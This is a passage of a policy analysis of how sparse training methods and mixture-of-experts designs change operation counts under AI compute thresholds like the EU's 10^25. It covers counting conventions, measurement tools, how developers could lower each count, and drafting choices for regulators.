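Zeros can also appear in activations. In *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity*, Haziza, Chou and colleagues (2025) study feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately and hold most of a typical dense model's weights. Their blocks have two weight matrices separated by squared ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. Training such a block takes six matrix multiplications, and four of them can use fewer operations because they involve the sparse activations or the matching error signals.

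### What the experiments saved

Thangarasa and colleagues, at Cerebras, set 75% of the weights in a 1.3-billion-parameter model's layers to zero before pre-training, then trained all the weights during fine-tuning. This cut the pre-training count from 2.36 × 10^20 operations to 9.48 × 10^19, a factor of 2.5. Attention between tokens and the vocabulary layer, about 20% of the dense total, stayed dense, which kept the reduction below a factor of four. The model lost little quality when turning structured data into text but did much worse at summarising articles, where its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 8.28 to 11.03. The factor of 2.5 compares operation counts, not training times, though *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024) reports faster training on Cerebras' newer CS-3 system.

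Hu and colleagues measured the speed of whole training steps. They used 2:4 sparsity in all three feed-forward calculations of GPT-2 models and trained densely for the last sixth of the run to recover quality. For the model with 774 million parameters, sparse training was 1.21 times as fast as dense training. In their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the error on unseen text rose from 2.399 to 2.489, although scores on language tests stayed about as good.

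Hu and colleagues also tested a smaller version of BERT, an older language model, with feed-forward layers half as wide. This dense model takes as many operations as a 2:4 one, and it scored slightly better than two earlier 2:4 training methods. Their method scored higher than the dense model, at 79.6 against 77.9.

Haziza and colleagues found almost no loss of quality with 2:4 activations in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Perplexity was 2.652, compared with 2.651 for dense training. But they only emulated the sparsity during training, so the chips still multiplied by the zeros. The speed-up of up to 1.3 times comes from separate tests of feed-forward blocks.

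A follow-up, *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026), made all six feed-forward multiplications sparse and trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, again finishing with dense steps. The models matched densely trained ones in quality. The paper's speed-ups of 1.35 and 1.39 times are estimates from tests of single multiplications, and the higher one cannot be right. The 7-billion-parameter model took 10,000 sparse steps and 38,000 dense ones, so even if the sparse steps had taken no time, the run would have been only 1.26 times as fast as a fully dense one. If sparse steps are 2.2 times as fast as dense ones, the figure given in the paper, the whole run would be about 1.13 times as fast.

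The effect on the operation count is also modest. Feed-forward layers account for at most 80% of operations in the paper's analysis. If the sparse steps had skipped all of those operations, the total for the 7-billion-parameter model would have fallen by 17%.

Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, trained models in which more than 99% of the feed-forward activations were zero, in no fixed pattern. These sparse models performed about as well as dense ones. The smallest sparse model, with 0.5 billion parameters, trained 1.5% more slowly than its dense counterpart. The largest, with 2 billion, trained 21.9% faster, partly because it processed more text at once.

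The method could remove far more operations than the speed-up suggests. Each feed-forward block has three weight matrices and so nine matrix multiplications, only one of which stays dense. If feed-forward layers accounted for 60% of a run, the number of operations performed would fall by roughly half, but a 21.9% faster run takes only 18% less time. The chip does much of the sparse work on its ordinary arithmetic circuits, whose peak rate on an H100 is about a fifteenth of the matrix circuits' dense 16-bit rate.

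| Experiment | Largest model | What was sparse | Training speed-up | Quality, dense to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thangarasa and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 75% of layer weights | Not given (2.5 times fewer operations) | Summarising perplexity 8.28 to 11.03 |
| Hu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 2:4 weights and error signals | 1.21, measured at 774 million | Loss 2.399 to 2.489 |
| Haziza and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 2:4 activations | Up to 1.3 for feed-forward blocks alone | Perplexity 2.651 to 2.652 |
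| Madhyastha and colleagues | 7 billion | Weights and activations | 1.39 estimated, about 1.13 recalculated | Loss 1.863 to 1.866 |
| Cetin and colleagues | 2 billion | Over 99% of feed-forward activations | 1.22, measured | Test accuracy 49.1% to 48.8% |

A pattern that requires fewer zeros may be easier to adopt. *SpenseGPT* (2026) describes the strict requirement for 50% zeros as an obstacle, because models need a lot of extra training to recover from it. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026) instead keeps six of every eight weights, in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Skipping the other two can save at most a quarter of the operations in each affected calculation.

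### The RigL convention

Many papers on sparse training count operations the same way as *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the RigL training method. These papers add up the multiplications and additions in a forward pass, leave out those involving zero weights, and count the backward pass as twice the forward pass. If a forward pass takes *f*<sub>D</sub> operations in the dense network and *f*<sub>S</sub> in the sparse one, training takes 3*f*<sub>D</sub> and 3*f*<sub>S</sub> operations per example, respectively.

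RigL needs slightly more operations because it moves the zeros during training. At regular intervals, it removes the smallest weights and adds new ones where the correction would be largest. To find where, it calculates corrections for every weight, including those currently at zero. An older method, Sparse Networks from Scratch (SNFS), calculates all these corrections at every step. The table shows the effect for a network with 90% zeros, where *f*<sub>S</sub> is a tenth of *f*<sub>D</sub> and RigL moves the zeros every 100 steps.

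| Method | Operations per example | Share of dense training |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 3*f*<sub>D</sub> | 100% |
| Zeros in fixed places | 3*f*<sub>S</sub> | 10% |
| RigL | (300*f*<sub>S</sub> + 2*f*<sub>S</sub> + *f*<sub>D</sub>) ÷ 101 | 10.3% |
| SNFS | 2*f*<sub>S</sub> + *f*<sub>D</sub> | 40% |

If the share of zeros changes during training, the count has to use the average number of non-zero weights. For a model that averages 6 billion non-zero weights over a trillion training tokens, the six-operations formula gives 3.6 × 10^22 operations. *The Journey Matters* (2025) found that sparse and dense models with the same average number of non-zero weights and the same number of training tokens ended up with similar errors.

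The RigL convention counts operations as if the hardware skipped every zero, which it often does not. Sundar and Dwaraknath (2021), in *Reproducibility Report Rigging the Lottery*, repeated the work on GPUs, using masks to hold weights at zero. The formula gave a tenth of the dense operations, but training took as long as before because the GPUs still multiplied by the zeros. When they removed whole channels, training time fell to a tenth, but accuracy on one image test dropped from 91.7% to 87.0%.

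GPU software has improved since then, but not enough to make skipping automatic. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) found that the standard routine for skipping blocks of zeros in PyTorch, the most common software for training models, could not match the speed of dense multiplication, while custom code was up to 2.33 times as fast as dense multiplication. An operation count from a sparse-training paper is therefore theoretical unless the paper specifies which code ran.

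Some published figures for the savings are wrong. In arguing against compute thresholds, *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) says that sparse training reduced the operations for a set of image models by 200% on average, which is impossible because a count cannot fall by more than 100%.

### The cost of finding zeros

The RigL convention leaves out the work of choosing which weights to remove. Leaving it out makes little difference to the operation count, even when that work takes a lot of time.

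Hu and colleagues choose a pattern for each block of 16 weights by testing all 90 candidates, which takes about 180 operations per weight. They repeat the search every 40 steps, so it averages 4.5 operations per weight per step. Training on a batch of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each takes about 98,000 operations per weight. In their timings, finding and applying the zeros takes about 1% of a training step.

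For activations, the search must be repeated at every step. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) describes a test in which the software kept only the largest 2% of activations in a feed-forward block. The dense block took 33 milliseconds, while the sparse one took 89 with an older selection method and 38 with a faster one. Selection consists mostly of comparisons, which are neither additions nor multiplications, though the AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation may be broad enough to include them. Each activation takes thousands of operations to calculate, so a few comparisons would add very little to the count.

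### Masked and sparse attention

For a text of *n* tokens, the full table of attention scores has *n*² entries. The causal mask lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens, which leaves *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 entries. This is 10 of the 16 entries for four tokens, and almost exactly half of the entries for 4,096 tokens.

Software usually processes the table in blocks and skips only those that the mask hides completely. With 4,096 tokens and blocks of 128 by 128, it calculates 528 of the 1,024 blocks, or 52%.

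Sparse attention skips more operations. In one common form, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, called a window. Other models use a small scoring component to choose which tokens to attend to. If that component compares every pair of tokens, its operations also belong in the count.

The choice of formula can greatly change the count for long texts. Suppose a model has layers 4,096 numbers wide and trains only on texts of 131,072 tokens, and the six-operations formula gives 8 × 10^24 operations. At that length, computing the full table of scores takes four times as many operations as the calculations that use the parameters.

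| What the formula includes | Tokens compared with each token, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | None | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Full table of scores | 131,072 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Scores allowed by the causal mask | About 65,500 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Scores within a window of 4,096 tokens | About 4,030 | 9.0 × 10^24 |

If the model uses the window, it performs about 9.0 × 10^24 operations, which is below 10^25, but a formula for full or causal attention would give a count well above 10^25. In practice the difference is usually smaller, because developers tend to train on very long texts only briefly, near the end of training.

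The six-operations formula and the more detailed version in Madhyastha and colleagues' paper leave out the scores, while Epoch AI's formula includes the full table of scores. None of these formulas adjusts for a window, so a developer who uses a window has to change the number of tokens compared.

### A run near the EU threshold

Suppose a training run has a dense-equivalent count of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, with 60% of them, or 7.2 × 10^24, in feed-forward layers. Each of the three feed-forward calculations then takes 2.4 × 10^24. If 2:4 circuits halve two of the three, they save 2.4 × 10^24 operations in total, and the performed count is

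1.2 × 10^25 − 2.4 × 10^24 = 9.6 × 10^24

which is below the EU's 10^25 threshold. Small changes to the training method can move the result.

| How the run treats zeros | Performed operations |
|---|---|
| Masks only, with ordinary multiplication | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 2:4 in two of the three calculations | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| The same, with the last sixth of training dense | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 2:4 in all three calculations | 8.4 × 10^24 |
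| The same, with the last sixth of training dense | 9.0 × 10^24 |

The total in the third row is exactly 10^25, and the threshold applies only above that number. Training longer to make up for lost quality could also use up the saving. A run at 9.6 × 10^24 would cross the threshold with about 4% more tokens.

The chip-hour method can give an estimate that matches neither the performed count nor the dense-equivalent one. In Hu and colleagues' timings, sparse multiplications ran about 1.65 times as fast as dense ones, not twice as fast, so the run with two sparse calculations would take 84% of the dense time. If the developer measured utilisation on dense steps and applied it to the whole run, the estimate would be about 1.01 × 10^25. Using an MFU based on the dense formula would bring the estimate back to 1.2 × 10^25.

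The wording of the EU rules favours counting only the operations performed. The dense-equivalent count is 25% higher, which is within the Commission's 30% margin, but the developer should still give the AI Office both numbers.

### What measuring tools report

PyTorch's built-in counter, FlopCounterMode, counts operations from the shapes of the matrices. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix counts as 2*mkn* operations, whatever values they contain. If a developer only masks the weights, the chip also performs this many operations.

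The count for 2:4 circuits depends on how the code calls them. If the counter registers an ordinary multiplication, it reports the dense-equivalent number. If the code calls a special sparse routine for which the counter has no formula, the counter adds nothing. In the example above, leaving out the two sparse calculations would give 7.2 × 10^24, a quarter below the performed count. Developers can fix this by adding their own formulas. The counter's standard attention formulas include the full table of scores, ignoring the causal mask, so they overstate the work in attention by almost a factor of two.

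NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, reads counters built into the chip, so its counts include multiplications by zero that the chip performs but not attention blocks that the software skips. It has separate measures for matrix operations with sparsity on and off, but their names do not show whether the "on" figure includes skipped operations.

A developer can check whether a profiler counts skipped operations by multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices once densely, which takes 1.37 × 10^11 operations, and once with 2:4 weights. If the profiler reports the same number both times, its sparse figure is dense-equivalent, but if the number halves, the figure covers only the operations performed. Profiling slows training considerably, so developers normally measure a few steps and scale up the result, sampling sparse and dense phases separately.

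### What a developer should record

A developer who skips zeros in training should keep enough information to calculate both counts:

- For each type of layer, which of the three calculations were sparse, in what pattern and during which steps.
- The routines that ran, with timings against dense versions, to show that the chips skipped the zeros and did not just multiply by them.
- The share of zeros over time, if it varies. In Haziza and colleagues' models, about half of the activations were zero at the start and 85% to 98% later, so a single reading would mislead.
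- Any steps that calculated corrections for every weight, and the method for choosing the zeros.
- The length of the texts in each phase, the attention mask or window, and whether the attention count uses the full table.
- The name and version of each measuring tool, any formulas the developer added, and the result of a test on a multiplication of known size.

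## Choosing what a threshold should count

A regulator deciding whether skipped operations count toward a training threshold could choose among four counts: performed, dense-equivalent, all-parameter and effective compute. Effective compute adjusts for efficiency by counting the operations a reference design would have needed to reach the same performance.

A good count should rise with a model's capabilities, and outsiders should be able to check it. Developers should not be able to lower it by changing only how they report it, and it should keep its meaning when hardware changes. The four counts differ most in how well they track capabilities.

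### How much more sparse models get from each operation

At the Chinese technology company Ant Group, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to compare dense and mixture-of-experts designs. They express the difference as efficiency leverage (EL):

EL = *C*<sub>dense</sub> ÷ *C*<sub>MoE</sub>

Leverage is the number of training operations a dense model needs to reach a given loss, a measure of error in predicting text, divided by the number a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same loss. It rose as the share of experts running on each token fell and as the training budget grew. At a budget of 10^22 operations, the fitted formula predicted a leverage of more than 7 for a model that runs about 3% of its experts on each token.

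To test the prediction, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens. One was dense, with 6.1 billion parameters. The other had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active. The sparse model finished with a lower loss and did slightly better on a set of tests. The six-operations formula gives these totals for the pair:

| Count | Sparse model | Dense model | Sparse ÷ dense |
|---|---|---|---|
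| Performed or dense-equivalent | 5.1 × 10^21 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.14 |
| All-parameter | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.9 |
| Effective compute, with the dense model as reference | About 3.7 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^22 | About 1 |

The sparse model's count is a seventh of that of the model it equals if only performed operations are included, and almost three times as high as that model's if all parameters are included. A dense-equivalent count is no better here than a count of performed operations, because idle experts contain no skipped zeros to add back.

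Part of the advantage comes from training on more text. The team's formulas imply that, with a budget of 10^20 operations, the best sparse model that runs 4 of 64 experts uses about 35% fewer operations on each token than the best dense model, so it can train on about 54% more tokens.

A year later, Amazon researchers Sarkar, Tang and Zha found the same pattern in models they trained with up to 79 billion parameters (*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, 2026). At every training budget they examined, the loss kept falling as the idle share of parameters grew, up to about 98%, the highest share in their data.

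However, each of those operations took longer. For a cluster of 512 chips, Sarkar and colleagues estimate that the design with the lowest loss takes 1.7 times as long per operation as the least sparse one, partly because chips have to exchange tokens between experts. With only 32 chips and five days, the best design was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design. Even if a sevenfold saving in operations came with the full 1.7-fold increase in time per operation, it would still reduce chip time about fourfold.

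Ant Group's team then used the sparse design at a much larger scale in Ling-1T, described in the Ling Team's *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). The model has a trillion parameters, 51 billion of them active, and was pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 6.1 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's 10^25 threshold. With a leverage of 7, a dense model would have needed about 4.3 × 10^25 operations to match Ling-1T. The team did not train such a dense model, so the sevenfold figure is extrapolated from runs more than a hundred times smaller.

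Tian and colleagues found that the advantage of sparse models over dense ones grows with scale, while Abnar and colleagues saw no significant difference between training budgets. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), examines when adding experts mainly changes a constant factor. A regulator could correct for a constant advantage by lowering the threshold once, but would have to keep lowering it if the advantage grew with scale.

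Loss may also exaggerate the advantage of sparse models in some of the abilities that worry regulators. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) varied the number of experts and how many ran on each token. For the same budget, sparser models were better at memorisation. On reasoning tasks, models that ran more experts per token did better even when their pre-training loss was the same. Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per parameter and got worse when models had too few.

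Abnar and colleagues found a similar weakness in reading comprehension, where sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss. They suggest that this may be because sparse models perform fewer operations on each token when they run, and that writing out intermediate reasoning could partly make up for this. For such tasks, the number of operations performed probably tracks ability better than the sevenfold figure implies.

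### Checking and gaming each count

| Count | How well it tracks capability | What an outsider can check | How a developer could lower it | Effect of chips that skip more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performed | Too low for sparse models | Chip-hours and hardware counters | Run fewer experts or skip more zeros | The count falls |
| Dense-equivalent | Too low for models with idle experts | The model's design and training records | Delete zeros instead of skipping them | None |
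| All-parameter | Too high for models with idle experts | The stored weights and the token count | Use the same weights several times per token | None |
| Effective compute | Well, if the performance test is good | Little without testing the model | Do badly on the test deliberately | None |

The main advantage of the dense-equivalent count is that it gives the same total on every chip. But the total depends on how a developer stores the model. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has zeros in half its columns throughout training. The forward pass takes about 34 million dense-equivalent operations per token. If the developer deletes the empty columns, the matrix shrinks to 4,096 × 2,048 and the count falls to about 17 million, although the output is identical.

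An all-parameter count is easy to calculate, but nobody can check it against chip-hours because it includes operations the chips never performed. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) found that loss is almost flat around the best ratio of total to active parameters, so a developer could also lower the count by adjusting that ratio, without hurting performance much. Running the same layers twice on each token would double the work without raising the count, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

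Effective compute tracks capability best because it is based on performance. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, nevertheless advise regulators against using it for now. Researchers have not agreed on which performance test to use or when in a model's development to apply it. A regulator could know the result only after training and might need confidential information to verify it.

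Publishing a multiplier for each level of sparsity would be simpler. For example, a rule could multiply a model's operation count by seven if the model runs 3% of its experts. But this would write one company's fitted formula into law, and developers would design their models around the points where the multiplier changes.

Performed operations are the best default. They correspond to physical chip time, they roughly track what a developer spends, and current legal wording already favours them. Their main fault is that they give sparse models a low score. This distorts comparisons less when most leading models share that advantage, as the largest open models of 2026 do because they are sparse.

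Heim and Koessler do not consider the exact details of counting critical, since the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. They are right about skipped zeros. If a run's dense-equivalent count is 25% above its performed count, the gap equals about two months of growth. But DeepSeek-V3's all-parameter count is 18 times its active-parameter count, which equals about two years of growth. A rule therefore has to specify whether operations for idle experts count, even if it leaves some vagueness about zeros.

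### Objections to compute thresholds, and replies

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and the leading critic of compute thresholds, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed threshold, and that nobody gave a scientific justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. One of her examples is sparsity, where developers remove weights, or temporarily set some to zero during training, and so can reduce the theoretical operation count without making the model less capable.

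Hooker recommends including "all FLOP" for mixture-of-experts models because the final performance depends on every expert. Adding up the training that each expert received gives the performed count, so the recommendation does not require an all-parameter count. It does rule out counting only a few selected experts and ignoring the tokens that the others processed.

Gupta and colleagues also use sparse training as evidence that capability can rise while operations fall. In another of their examples, image classifiers improved from 81.8% to 84.4% accuracy in less than a year while operations fell 42%, from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. Counts that small must be for processing one image, so they do not show how training totals changed. The researchers propose paying more attention to the data that models use.

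A dense-equivalent count would resolve the objection about skipped zeros, but no way of counting operations would resolve the objection that better designs reach the same capability with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these links is exact. They therefore want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs.

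Using a threshold only as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that some models above it are harmless, because further tests can clear them. It is a weaker answer for sparse models, because a capable model that stays below the threshold is never sent on for those tests.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also defends thresholds, noting that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas a compute threshold can apply beforehand. It also argues that the burden falls on a few companies, once or twice a year. That is less true of the EU's 10^25 threshold now that tens of models are approaching it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. That pattern helps regulators find the leading models, but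 not a sparse model that is nearly as capable and was trained with less compute.

Sparsity also complicates the claim that developers cannot easily get around a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that using less compute normally makes a model less capable, but they assume a fixed architecture and training algorithm. A developer that switches from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model changes the architecture and can use less compute without losing capability.

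A model that falls below a threshold for commercial reasons is no less capable than one whose developer was avoiding the rules. The usual reply to concerns about evasion is that developers adopt sparsity to save money. This is convincing about motive, since a sevenfold reduction in operations is valuable to any developer, whether or not a law applies. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which opposes such thresholds, describes compute as a major cost that developers learn to use more efficiently. Heim and Koessler call such gains natural progress, not evasion.

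Developers' motives could also change. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that thresholds give developers an incentive to game the count. Cohere develops AI models itself, and its primer draws heavily on Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, so the two sources are not independent. Still, a developer just above a threshold has a real incentive to run fewer experts, because doing so could save money and avoid legal duties.

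As a measure, training compute may have a bigger problem than sparsity. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that had extra training in reasoning. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, though o1 also spent longer on each answer. The extra training probably took less than 10% as many operations as GPT-4o's pre-training, so a count that treats all operations alike would be only slightly higher for o1.

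Epoch AI adds that regulators could handle progress limited to pre-training by updating thresholds periodically. Expert sparsity is this kind of progress, so it is one of the easier problems to correct.

### Designating models below the EU threshold

The AI Act gives the European Commission a way to reach capable models that the compute threshold misses. Under Article 51, it can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if training took fewer than 10^25 operations. According to Heim and Koessler, the criteria in the Act as adopted in 2024 include:

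- the number of parameters
- the quality and quantity of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the types of input and output
- the model's capabilities
- its reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users.

The first criterion suits sparse models, because a trillion-parameter model such as Ling-1T would stand out even though its operation count is below the threshold. But the number of parameters alone is weak evidence of capability, so the Commission would need test results as well. Heim and Koessler point out that a mixture-of-experts design can greatly increase the number of parameters without necessarily making a model more capable, and that pruning can reduce the number without making the model less capable.

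The regulator also has to know that the model exists. It might learn of a model below the notification threshold only through published weights, press reports or heavy use. This is a particular problem for closed models whose developers publish neither the total nor the active parameter count.

California and New York have no equivalent designation route. A sparse model whose count of performed operations is below their threshold is not legally a frontier model, however capable it is, so periodic review matters more in those states.

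Heim and Koessler criticise the Act for listing more efficient hardware as a reason to update the threshold, because better hardware normally makes operations cheaper without changing what a given number of operations can achieve. Zero skipping is an exception because it reduces the number of operations performed for the same model.

### Whether dense ratings understate chips

A dense rating understates the performance of any chip whose owner can use its sparse mode, but so far the effect on training is small. The largest measured gains in training speed from skipping zeros are a little over 20%, in models with at most 2 billion parameters. The gain can be larger when running a finished model, and NVIDIA's Rubin makes it easier to get because the chip can impose sparsity without retraining.

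If the calculations that Rubin speeds up take 30% of a model's running time and become twice as fast, the whole model runs about 1.18 times as fast. Rubin's advertised sparse rate is 1.43 times its dense rate, so in this example a dense rating understates the gain and a sparse rating overstates it by a similar amount.

A regulator could count a sparse rate only if the chip reaches it on an unmodified model and the model's answers stay within a set margin of the dense ones. This test would separate Rubin's feature from gains that require heavy pruning. But the regulator would have to choose the test models and the margin, and TPP would no longer be a simple theoretical peak. The added complexity is not yet justified for a rule aimed mainly at training.

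For mixture-of-experts models, memory and the links between chips matter more than the sparse rate, because the chips together have to store all the experts and exchange tokens. The US policy on exports to China covers memory bandwidth, but export classification 3A090 no longer has a link-speed condition.

### Drafting choices and their costs

The easiest way to improve a training threshold is to add a sentence specifying which operations count. The sentence could read: "Count the additions and multiplications that the hardware carries out on the model's own numbers, except repeats of a step already counted. Do not count skipped operations or experts that do not run."

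This sentence would settle how to treat idle experts, skipped zeros and recomputed activations. But a developer could then bring a model below the threshold by using chips that skip zeros, and would need records to prove it had used them. Putting the sentence in a statute would also make it slow to change if zero skipping became common. Guidance is easier to update but is not binding.

If developers had to report active parameters, total parameters and training tokens, a regulator could calculate both the active-parameter and all-parameter operation counts. The AI Act already requires providers to document the number of parameters, so in the EU the main change would be reporting two parameter figures instead of one. The regulator would have to define which components are active, because developers differ on whether to count embeddings and output heads.

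The larger drawback is that the figures reveal design choices that many developers keep secret. The duty would also have to start well below the main threshold, for example at 10^24 operations, to cover capable sparse models, so it would apply to smaller companies. Confidential reports to the regulator would limit the commercial harm but would not reduce the paperwork.

A rule for chips could require manufacturers to state a dense and a sparse rate for every number format. This would take NVIDIA and AMD little extra work. It would take more work for a company that has never published a dense rate, and a chip without a dense mode would first need a definition of its dense rate. Publishing two official rates makes it easier to use the wrong one, so the rule should specify which rate determines the chip's classification.

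Scheduled review is the main remedy for the sparse models' advantage, and it is the most expensive of the four. Heim and Koessler suggested checking the US thresholds at least every couple of months. An annual review, like the one California requires, would keep the thresholds stable for longer, which would help developers because training runs take months to plan. On either schedule, the regulator would need staff and up-to-date comparisons of sparse and dense models trained on the same data, which are costly to produce.

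Hooker would instead use a moving threshold that selects the top 5% to 10% of models on an index of several measures. The threshold would adjust without new legislation, but a developer could not know before training whether its model would be included, because that would depend on other developers' models.

A review might also lead to a much lower threshold. Fully offsetting a sevenfold advantage from sparsity would mean cutting the EU's threshold from 10^25 to about 1.4 × 10^24. The lower threshold would cover DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, A.X K2 and both DeepSeek-V4 models when their compute is counted using active parameters. It would also cover dense models trained with as little as a seventh of the compute in the current threshold, although they gain no capability from sparsity.
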